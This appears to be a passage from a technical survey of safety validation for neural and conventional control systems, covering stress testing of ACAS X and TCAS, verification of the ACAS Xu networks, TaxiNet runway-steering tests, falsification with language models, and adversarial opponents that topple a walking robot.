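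As an example, suppose an encounter lasts two steps and begins with an intruder flying above the tested aircraft. A failure occurs if the intruder loses a total of 200 feet or more. In each step, the intruder's pilot holds height with probability 0.80, drifts down 100 feet with probability 0.19, or dives 200 feet with probability 0.01. The penalty for ending without a failure is 1,000.

| Intruder's two moves | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Failure? | Total reward |
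|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | 0.64 | −0.45 | No | −1,000.45 |
| Hold, drift | 0.152 | −1.88 | No | −1,001.88 |
| Drift, drift | 0.0361 | −3.32 | Yes | −3.32 |
| Hold, dive | 0.008 | −4.83 | Yes | −4.83 |
| Drift, dive | 0.0019 | −6.27 | Yes | −6.27 |
| Dive, dive | 0.0001 | −9.21 | Yes | −9.21 |

The search should return two gentle drifts, which a tester looking for dramatic manoeuvres might have overlooked. If the penalty were only 2, holding height twice would score −2.45, and the search would return a safe run.

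Koren and colleagues point out that the result also limits the probability of any other failure, since none is likelier than the one returned. This limit holds only if the search has found the true optimum, and it applies to each run separately. In the example, the likeliest failure has a probability of 0.036, while the total probability of failure is 0.056, counting both orders of the mixed moves. In a real encounter, very many slightly different runs may end in failure, and their combined probability could be far greater than that of the likeliest one.

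Real encounters have too many possible runs to list. The FAA had also supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state was inaccessible, so the search could not save the state of a run and return to it. Lee and colleagues solved this by having the search choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any point by replaying the seeds that led there.

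The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences. At each known point it picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours neglected seeds. Now and then the search also adds a new random seed to the choices. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the way. It always keeps the best complete run so far.

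### Failures in ACAS X and TCAS

Lee and colleagues, who were part of the team validating ACAS X, tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the table-based version for airliners. Every simulated aircraft carried the system, the sensors were perfect, and pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. The disturbances were the pilots' own choices of speed, climb and turn, drawn from a statistical model of American radar data. The oracle flagged near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. Fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision.

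With two aircraft, the search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting positions. These positions came from a distribution that favours dangerous encounters, so 18% is not an accident rate. For the other 82, nobody knows whether a failure was impossible or the search missed one. Plain random simulation found no near mid-air collisions from the same kind of starting positions, even with as much computing time as the search.

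Several failures depended on timing. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. Other failures involved fast turns combined with fast climbs or descents, pilots who first moved against the advisory and then obeyed it, or an aircraft in level flight that suddenly climbed or descended into the other's path. Most had more than one cause. Some are probably even rarer than in the model, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, and the simulator didn't include the effect of those warnings.

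With three converging aircraft, the search found failures from 25 of 100 starting positions. The most important was a fault in how ACAS X coordinates aircraft, which it does in pairs by settling which one climbs and which descends. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level and they fly around it. In these failures, all three received conflicting messages and the system told them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation.

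Lee and colleagues also searched for cases in which one system fails and another succeeds, a method they call differential stress testing. Two simulators, one for each system, run side by side with the same seeds. The search's reward is the usual final reward for the first simulator minus that for the second, plus the log-probabilities from both. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, it found 39 in which only TCAS failed.

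In one of the 28, both aircraft were changing height at more than 70 feet a second. TCAS issued no advisory, and they passed safely. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in height before they could, and a stronger advisory in the same direction then brought them back together. Many of the TCAS failures came from advisories that reversed too late. In one, the pilots' delayed responses made the aircraft cross in height three times.

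The counts of 28 and 39 are weak evidence about which system is safer, because the search keeps up to ten runs from each starting position and these may be near copies. Counting starting positions is better, and gives 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in twenty. But these counts measure how easily the search finds a failure, not how often pilots would encounter one. Better evidence comes from 75 million random encounters, in which ACAS X had 17% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. It also issued about half as many alerts in a separate set of encounters. A system can therefore be safer overall than its predecessor and still fail in some encounters that the predecessor would have handled successfully.

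The developers used the reports to assess the remaining risk and guide further work on the design. They already knew about the three-aircraft fault, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. Other failures can't be fixed without drawbacks. ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by alerting earlier, but that would bring back the unnecessary alerts it was built to reduce. Ranking such failures by likelihood helps designers justify accepting some of them.

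### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

A search can miss failures, and developers faced this problem with the ACAS Xu networks. An earlier certification effort had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left gaps between the tested inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that can rule out failures anywhere in a chosen region of inputs.

The ACAS Xu networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU is either active and outputs z, or inactive and outputs zero. Once every neuron's status is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which the standard simplex method can solve. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to differ from max(0, z) and correcting it later.

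Reluplex can check, for example, whether a tiny network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) can output at least 0.5 for an input between 0 and 1. It starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. For the sum to be right, the first neuron's output must then be 0.5, but its input is still zero. Reluplex repairs this mismatch by raising the input to 0.5, which makes x equal 0.5. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and correctly returns zero, so x = 0.5 is an answer, found without considering the active and inactive cases separately. Reluplex splits a neuron into those two cases only after five repairs.

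Reluplex tests a property by searching for a counterexample, an input that violates it. If it shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the input region. Guy Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
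| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Counterexamples in 35, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and flying away more slowly: no "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far away: "clear" (two separate regions) | 2 | Proved | 50 and 5.5 hours |
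| Intruder near, after a "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation, after a "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The last counterexample exposed a real error, an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 counterexamples arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even for a distant intruder, which the investigators later decided was acceptable. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that they revised the oracle rather than the networks, and a proof's usefulness depends on the property chosen as the oracle.

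Proof time can rise steeply as the region being checked grows. In a separate test, Guy Katz and colleagues checked whether one network's advice could change if each input moved by up to δ. At one input point, the proof took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Reluplex was still a large advance. Given eight simple queries and a four-hour limit, it solved them all in at most 93 seconds each, while no rival program solved more than three.

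The implementation also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Guy Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but did not rigorously bound it, though interval arithmetic would have let them do so.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each property in the table concerns a single decision. For example, one proof shows that no network advises "clear" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the tested aircraft flying at 980 feet a second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They would meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so if they are at the same height, even the right advice would come far too late to prevent a collision. The property would also hold for a network that advised turning the wrong way.

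A whole encounter is a closed loop, in which each advisory also determines which of the 45 networks makes the next decision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that verification must include the aircraft's motion. It also provides two open-source systems for this, because some versions of ACAS X were not public. A verifier must follow every state the aircraft could reach, and errors in its bounds can accumulate, as they did for Cyranka and colleagues' deep cart-pole network. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) addresses this by training a second network to imitate the aircraft's motion and verifying the two networks together. But the proof then depends on how well the second network imitates a real aircraft.

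Three years after Reluplex, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reported that there was still no proof that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) then showed that the compressed system is unsafe. Bak and Tran rounded the possible states to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to find which starting states could lead to them. The system failed even though they assumed perfect sensors, pilots who obey instantly, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. Because slow pilots or noisy sensors cannot explain this failure, it is stronger evidence against the networks than most of the individual proofs are in their favour. The result applies to an early prototype, not to the ACAS X tables that regulators have since accepted.

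### Current use in the air and at sea

In 2018, RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Sydney Katz and colleagues describe stress testing as one part of a much larger body of evidence. The developers spent 15 months alternating between simulating the system and adjusting it. They flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, then had airline pilots use the system in normal operation for nine months. That last stage revealed faults that still needed correction in the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft.

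The accepted system still uses a table, not a neural network. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard problem in network verification, and researchers continue to develop Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on it to verify convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. But Sydney Katz and colleagues expect that certifying neural networks will require new regulatory processes.

Researchers have also applied adaptive stress testing to cars, flight management software and ships. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used it on a simulated ship with a deliberately simple avoidance system. When a collision threatens, the ship slows to half throttle and turns to starboard. It can respond to only one other vessel at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about in advance. A trained policy steers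 two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints during the voyage.

Lee and colleagues' search starts again for every encounter, while this policy learns from 100 traffic situations and can then act in any of them immediately. Training takes at least five days on 64 processor cores. The best version caused collisions in 66.8% of the situations, averaged over five training runs. It uses memory of earlier observations, which Sitorus and colleagues consider an advantage. But a version without memory averaged 65.2%, with a wider spread, so the benefit is unproven.

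Sitorus and colleagues also replace the reward based on log-probabilities from a model of real traffic with one that penalises abrupt changes of course and gives a bonus for heading towards an interception. The resulting collisions look smooth and plausible, but this reward does not establish that they are the most likely ones.

Sitorus and colleagues then made the avoidance system turn the ship to port instead of starboard and changed nothing else. The share of situations ending in collision fell from 68% to 19%. A tester who reused the old policy would have concluded that the new version was much safer. But after further training against both versions, the policy caused collisions in 55% of situations, so most of the apparent improvement came from testing the new system with an opponent trained on the old one.

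## Steering an aircraft along a runway by camera

TaxiNet is a Boeing research prototype that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple control law converts these estimates into a steering command. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input, but TaxiNet takes thousands of pixels, and nobody can write an equation that predicts the camera's image from a given position and time of day. Most of its testers have therefore used X-Plane, a flight simulator that renders the runway realistically.

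Several groups have tested systems of this design, mostly under the same name, but with different networks and different definitions of failure. One network takes 128 grey pixels, while another has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Depending on the study, failure means straying 1.5 m, 8 m or 10 m from the centreline. Failure rates from different studies therefore can't be compared.

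### Random scenes and a margin of failure

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenes, simulates them and checks each run against a written requirement. Boeing supplied the network but at first did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had trained on, so they could not aim at known gaps. They varied six parameters:

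- the starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 m either way
- the starting point along the runway, up to 2,000 m from one end
- the starting heading, up to 30° either way
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, with six options from clear to stormy
- the amount of rain, which was zero in two-thirds of scenes

These ranges were the perturbation budget. Fremont and colleagues chose them so that an aircraft with good steering could always reach the centreline within ten seconds.

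Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many runs started further out than that, so the testers relaxed the rule: the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. They wrote this in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "at some time in the first ten seconds" (◇ with the subscript [0,10]) to ordinary logic. With e for the offset in metres, the requirement is

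◇₍₀,₁₀₎ □ (|e| ≤ 1.5)

A run either satisfies this formula or doesn't, which gives a search nothing to follow until it happens on a failure. Falsification tools therefore convert the formula into a margin, ρ, which researchers in the field call its "robustness". The margin is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it broke it, and its size shows by how much. The basic condition |e| ≤ 1.5 becomes 1.5 − |e|. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, "at some time" becomes a maximum, and "and" becomes the smaller of two margins. For TaxiNet this gives

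ρ = max₀≤ₜ≤₁₀ min over all s from t to 30 of (1.5 − |e(s)|)

Taking the minimum from a later start time can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so the maximum always occurs at t = 10. The margin is therefore 1.5 m minus the largest offset from t = 10 onward. An aircraft whose largest offset in that period is 1.2 m has a margin of 0.3 m, and one whose largest offset is 4 m has a margin of −2.5 m.

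TaxiNet failed so often that no guided search was needed to find failures. In more than 4,000 randomly drawn scenes, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time (with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points), and it left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Both rates are for scenes generated by the testers' program, not for real taxiing. The program is as likely to start the aircraft 8 m off-centre as on the centreline, but a pilot would seldom hand over control that far off-centre.

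### From failures to causes

VerifAI records the parameters and margin of every run in a table. Because there were only six parameters, Fremont and colleagues could look for patterns by plotting the margin against each one.

TaxiNet's performance varied most clearly with the starting point along the runway. It did about equally well from all starting points except those between roughly 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the aircraft typically ended up some 30 m from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings. Performance was also consistently poor in the early morning, which the testers attributed to dim light.

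The effect of clouds was harder to explain because it reversed during the day. At 8 am the network did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Poor light seemed unlikely to be the cause in the afternoon, since the images were bright and sharp and the network did very well at noon, when the light was strongest. The testers compared the images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which could explain why the network did better under cloud at 2 pm.

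They tested this explanation by varying only the time of day, with the same starting position and a clear sky. They ran the series twice, once normally and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. The margin fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows, but the fluctuations disappeared without them. This is much stronger evidence than the pattern with clouds, because only the shadows differed between the two series. Testers can't easily guess such causes in advance. The same team had written software to draw tyre marks on the runway, then dropped the marks because they had a negligible effect.

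Fremont and colleagues reran the failed scenes with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates to find out which part of the system was at fault. The aircraft met the requirement every time. The control law therefore works when its inputs are right, and the network's errors caused the failures. This test is possible for any system with a separate perception network if the simulator can supply the true values.

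### Retraining on the failures

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on images from the same program that had generated the test scenes. They kept the training set size and training settings unchanged for the first three networks below. For the last three, they took the network that had scored 82% and trained it further with 20% more images.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
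|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |
| 82% network, plus more ordinary images | 85% | not given |
| 82% network, plus images from a learned failure distribution | 82% | not given |
| 82% network, plus images of the crossing | 73% | not given |

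Most of the improvement came from the new set of random scenes, which covered a wide range of positions and lighting but wasn't based on the failures that the tests had found. Every new network also had an advantage over the original in the tests, because the test scenes came from the same program and runway as the new training images. The rise from 55% to 82% therefore doesn't show how much better the new network would be at another airport.

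Training networks on the failures had mixed results. The network that scored 86% was trained from scratch on a set in which half the images came from the stretch around the crossing, up from a fifth. It rarely left the runway there, but it still tended to drift several metres, and it did worse than the other new networks on the rest of the runway. When the testers added images of the crossing to an existing training set, success fell to 73%, compared with 85% when they added the same number of ordinary images. Each percentage comes from one trained network, so luck in training may account for part of this gap. Still, the result suggests that a network won't necessarily improve if developers keep adding its failures to its training data.

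The learned failure distribution in the table came from a margin-guided search called the cross-entropy method. Like the search that Cyranka and colleagues used on their pendulums, it shifts each new batch of cases towards the worst cases in the previous one. After about 1,200 runs, it had put 79% of its probability on starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m, which held 10% of the original scenes. The method located the crossing without a map, but training on the images it selected still gave no improvement.

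Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was never meant for deployment.

### Small disturbances to the image

Varying scene parameters tests only what a tester's program can draw, and real runways also have puddles, skid marks and spots of paint. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, altered the camera images directly. Their network had only 32 neurons and an input of 8 × 16 greyscale pixels, which made it practical to analyse mathematically. It steered a simulated Cessna moving at 5 m/s, using one image a second.

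The network looked safe in ordinary tests. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud, with the aircraft starting up to 5 m off-centre and 20° askew. After 20 seconds, it was never much more than a metre from the centreline. If a failure means leaving the taxiway, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on the failure rate in those conditions.

Each pixel in each image could then change by up to δ, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A program called Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, calculated which change within this limit would push the steering furthest left or right. The search therefore had to choose only a direction and a strength each second, instead of 128 pixel values. It used the adaptive stress testing reward, which is higher for likelier disturbances, and treated small changes as likelier than large ones.

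With δ at 0.027, the search found no way to push the aircraft 10 m from the centreline, which counted as leaving the taxiway. At 0.028, or about 7 grey levels out of 255, it succeeded in 26 steps. At 0.035, a constant push still failed, but a sequence of disturbances that turned the aircraft first right, then sharply left, sent it across the centreline and off the taxiway. At 0.040, a constant push to the left was enough.

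Random noise within the same budget of 0.035 never moved the aircraft more than 5 m off-centre, even though the testers drew 5,000 random disturbances for each image and used the most effective one. This search took about as long as Marabou's calculation. Noise is weak because the effects of the pixels mostly cancel. Suppose each of the 128 pixels can shift the steering by up to one unit. A calculated disturbance makes them all shift it the same way, for a total of 128. If each shift is instead a random number between −1 and 1, the total has a standard deviation of √(128/3), or about 6.5, and the best of 5,000 draws typically reaches only 24. A tester who used only random noise would therefore have passed this network at a budget a quarter larger than the one that breaks it.

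The failure at 0.035 also had an understandable cause. The aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, and the disturbances had much more effect on images taken there. When Julian and colleagues replayed the same strategy from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed in a gap and stayed on the taxiway otherwise. The disturbances also made the edge lines dark and hard to see, which suggests that the network depends on those lines.

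The method aims to find the most likely failures, but it is less clear that these are the most likely. The assumed probability depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so a pattern calculated for its effect on the network is treated as equally likely as random noise of the same strength. Even by this measure, the search missed more likely failures. Given six options for each image, it returned a 46-step failure with a log-probability of about −250. Those six included the two options from the earlier search at 0.035, which had produced a 21-step failure with a log-probability of −148.

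### Maps of unsafe starting positions

A search finds individual failures but leaves other starting positions unexamined. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) maps every starting state from which a TaxiNet network would steer the aircraft off the runway. Its experiments used a simulated Cessna at the same speed and on the same runway as in Julian and colleagues' work, but with a different network.

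Their map assigns each starting state x a value V(x), the smallest distance to the runway edge during the run that follows, with negative numbers for positions off the runway. This is the temporal-logic margin for the requirement "always less than 10 m from the centreline". If the aircraft moves from x to x′ in the next instant, then

V(x) = min(10 − |e|, V(x′))

where e is the offset in state x. The calculation can therefore work backwards from the runway edge without simulating whole runs. Chakraborty and Bansal laid a grid of 101 offsets, 101 positions along the runway and 101 headings, about a million states in all. At each one they rendered a single image and recorded the network's steering command, and a standard numerical method then filled in V. The resulting map is approximate, because it has no images from between the grid points.

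The whole process took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. That comparison is fair only for a complete map, because random simulation can find a first failure much sooner. It found one of the subtler failures about once in 145 runs, which takes about 15 minutes at six seconds a run. The map's advantage is that it shows how large each unsafe region is and where it ends.

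For comparison, they mapped the same aircraft with perfect estimates of its position. Some starts, such as those at the runway's edge with the aircraft facing outwards, are unsafe on both maps because no estimate could keep the aircraft safe. The network causes the difference between the maps. This difference was larger to the right of the centreline, where the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway.

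Another unsafe region, about 110 m along the runway, was caused by a painted marking near the side that the network mistook for the centreline. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely at night without the patch, because the marking was too dim to mislead the network. Elsewhere, darkness hid the real centreline, and the aircraft ran off the runway from positions that were safe in the morning. Testing only at night, on the assumption that it was the harder condition, would have missed the failure caused by the marking.

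Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, extended the method to five runways, three times of day and two kinds of sky. The number of grid points multiplies with each added condition, so they trained a neural network to approximate V for each runway. The aircraft's shadow is visible in the evening images, as it was in Fremont and colleagues' tests, but here it made little difference. This TaxiNet first shrinks each image with an averaging filter. Chakraborty and colleagues credit the filter for the network's steady performance under different skies, and it may also weaken the shadow's effect. A cause of failure found in one network may therefore be harmless to another that does the same job.

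Errors on single images predicted closed-loop failure poorly, as they had in the tests of steering networks for cars. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore used the maps rather than the size of the error to label images as safe or unsafe, and trained a second network to recognise unsafe ones during taxiing. Each time this monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft slowed slightly. On a sample runway, the share of unsafe starting states fell from 25.8% to 14.8%.

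The monitor was tuned to catch 99.5% of unsafe images, and in evening tests it caught 99.2% on average across the five runways, two of which were new to it. This tuning also caused false alarms. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, the monitor classified only about 71% of images correctly, so an aircraft there would often slow down unnecessarily.

They also retrained TaxiNet itself on unsafe images from one runway, with more success than Fremont and colleagues had with images of the crossing. They kept the original training images and adjusted the share of failures so that the network would not lose what it had already learned. The unsafe region shrank by 20%, and the average error in the estimates fell by 10% on a different runway. However, the aircraft did worse from some starting states on the second runway, and it still failed where another runway merged from the right.

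### Replacing the camera with a simpler model

A map shows which starts are unsafe but not how often the aircraft will leave the taxiway. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated the probability that an aircraft steered by the 24-layer TaxiNet would go more than 8 m off-centre or turn more than 35°. On 11,108 images from Boeing, the network's average error was 1.19 m in offset and 7.9° in heading. They grouped its outputs into five bands of offset and three of heading, and counted how often it put an image in the wrong band. For example, when the aircraft was heading straight, the network classed it as turned to one side in 30% of images. They then replaced the camera and the network with these frequencies in a small model of the whole system, and used a standard program to calculate the probability from that model.

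The calculation takes a fraction of a second, but it assumes that errors in successive images are independent, which the other TaxiNet studies make doubtful. Under that assumption, an error with a 30% probability would occur three times in a row with a probability of about 3%. But if a shadow causes the error, the shadow will still be there in the next image, and the probability of three in a row could be close to 30%. The bands are also coarse. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same bands and reports that the central one extends 1.6 m to either side of the centreline, so an aircraft that had just broken Boeing's 1.5 m rule could still count as centred.

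Other researchers replace only the camera, using a generative network trained to draw the runway image from the aircraft's offset, its heading and two numbers that represent variation between images. They join this generator to the steering network to form a single network with four inputs instead of thousands, few enough for verification programs to handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the joined network as a benchmark. A proof about the joined network covers only the images that the generator can draw. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) therefore checks its learned model of the taxiing camera against simulator images not used in training.

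### Current falsification methods

Most recent work on falsification tries to reduce the number of simulations, which usually take most of the computing time. One approach is to search on a faster imitation of the system. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) train a neural network to imitate how the system moves, convert it into a formula, and calculate the input that gives the formula the lowest margin. They then try this input on the real system. If the system passes, they add the run to the training data and repeat. On standard benchmarks, this method needed orders of magnitude fewer runs of the real system than methods that don't model its motion. The check on the real system is essential because an input that makes the imitation fail may not make the system fail.

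*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, September 2026) uses a language model for the search. The prompt contains the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten most recent attempts. For each attempt, it lists the margin, how the outputs changed over time, and the moment that determined the margin. The model proposes one new input, a simulator runs it, and the process repeats until a run has a negative margin.

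In one benchmark, a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, a margin of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, a margin of −0.2, which violates the requirement. A numerical search has to learn what the throttle does by trial, but a language model can infer it from the name. When the inputs were unnamed and it had only the margins, a small language model needed 25 simulations on average and failed to find a violation in one of ten attempts. When the prompt included the names and the requirement, it always found one, after 1.4 simulations on average.

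Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, with the best tool for each requirement in a 2025 falsification competition. The language model came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties, even though they stopped it after 100 simulations and the competition allowed 1,500. It did much worse on most of the requirements for systems controlled by a neural network. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded, with the average number of simulations per successful attempt in brackets.

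| Requirement | Language model | Best competition tool | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| Neural controller, NN | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Neural controller, NNβ | 0 | 10 (30.9) | 0 |
| Neural controller, NNx | 10 (1.0) | 10 (192.3) | 0 |
| Steam condenser with neural controller | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

On NN, even random inputs did far better than the language model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the names give clear hints about cause and effect, and a trained network's mistakes seldom follow from the names of its inputs. The benchmarks are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but GPT-5 mini is well behind the best current models, and stronger models generally did better in these tests.

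None of the benchmarks uses a camera. For TaxiNet, a language model might well guess from a parameter named "time of day" that dim light would cause trouble. But it couldn't infer from "distance along the runway" that another runway crosses at 1,450 m. Finding that out would still take simulations or a map of the airport.

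## Opponents trained to beat a policy: a walking robot and a Go program

The opponent that steered simulated ships into collisions was trained against a deliberately simple avoidance system. Researchers have also trained opponents against highly capable policies, including one that controls a four-legged walking robot and one that plays the board game Go.

### How an opponent learns

The tester freezes the parameters of the policy under test. The machine and its policy then become part of the opponent's environment, so training the opponent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the opponent's actions are disturbances within the budget. The tester has to be able to run the policy but doesn't need to see its parameters.

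An obvious reward for the opponent is the policy's own reward with the sign reversed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tried this on a four-legged walking robot, and the opponent never made it fall. If, for example, the robot loses one point for each clumsy step and a fall ends the run, the opponent gains a point for each clumsy step and nothing after a fall, so it learns to keep the robot stumbling without falling.

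Shi and colleagues instead charged the opponent one point for every step that the robot stayed up, and added a smaller reward for signs of trouble:

0.1·g + 0.05·(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + 5·Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ|/Tⱼ − 1)

Here g rises from −1 as the body tips over, ωₓ and ω_y are its rates of roll and pitch, τⱼ is the torque at joint j, and Tⱼ is that joint's torque limit. These terms guide the opponent before it causes its first fall, much as the margin ρ guides a falsification tool. Training took 240 rounds with all the terms, 650 without those for tilt and shaking, and 720 without the torque term.

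An opponent trained this way tends to flip its disturbance from one extreme to the other, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalized the product of the norms of the opponent network's layers. Each norm limits how much its layer can magnify a change in its input, so the product limits how much a small change in the observation can change the whole network's output.

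### Toppling a four-legged robot

Shi and colleagues tested ANYmal, a robot that weighs about 50 kg. They began with a simple policy that walks without sensing the terrain, and let the opponent push the body with up to 100 N forwards or backwards and 100 N sideways. They also tried four standard tests in the same force range: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and short impacts. The trained opponent made the robot fall every time, while none of the standard tests did so in 1,000 trials. By the rule of three, zero falls in 1,000 trials puts the failure rate under random pushes below about 0.3%.

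People did not do much better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded. Against those three, the robot lasted between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds against an opponent restricted to five changes a second. The comparison favors the opponent, which had far more than five minutes of practice, but it suggests that a short manual test would usually miss the weakness.

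The main target was a much stronger policy, which a team had used in winning the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. The opponent had three channels:

| Channel | What the opponent could change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Requested speed forwards and sideways, and rate of turn | ±0.5 m/s and ±0.5 radians/s |
| Observations | Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | ±3° on each axis |
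| Pushes | Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to its limit. A force of 15 N is about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag.

Combining any two of the three channels (commands, sensor errors and pushes) was enough to make the robot fall, as was combining all three, but no single channel was enough. A tester who varied each channel separately would therefore have passed this policy.

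The hardware tests attacked the robot only through its commands and observations, because nobody could reproduce the simulated forces on a real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the attack toppled the robot both in simulation and on flat ground in the laboratory, where the testers cut the run short to avoid damage. When they reduced the errors to 2°, the robot stayed up both times. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness isn't an artefact of the simulator.

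The attack is weaker evidence that the robot would fall in ordinary use. Motion capture showed that the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° on flat indoor ground, so errors of this size do occur. But ordinary estimation errors aren't timed to fit the robot's movements and the opponent's own commands, as the errors in the attack were. Shi and colleagues call the risk non-negligible, though they didn't measure how often harmful sequences arise by chance.

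Controllers that aren't learned can have such weaknesses too. The same method toppled a simulated robot run by a conventional controller, which plans the robot's movements from equations.

### The smallest successful disturbance

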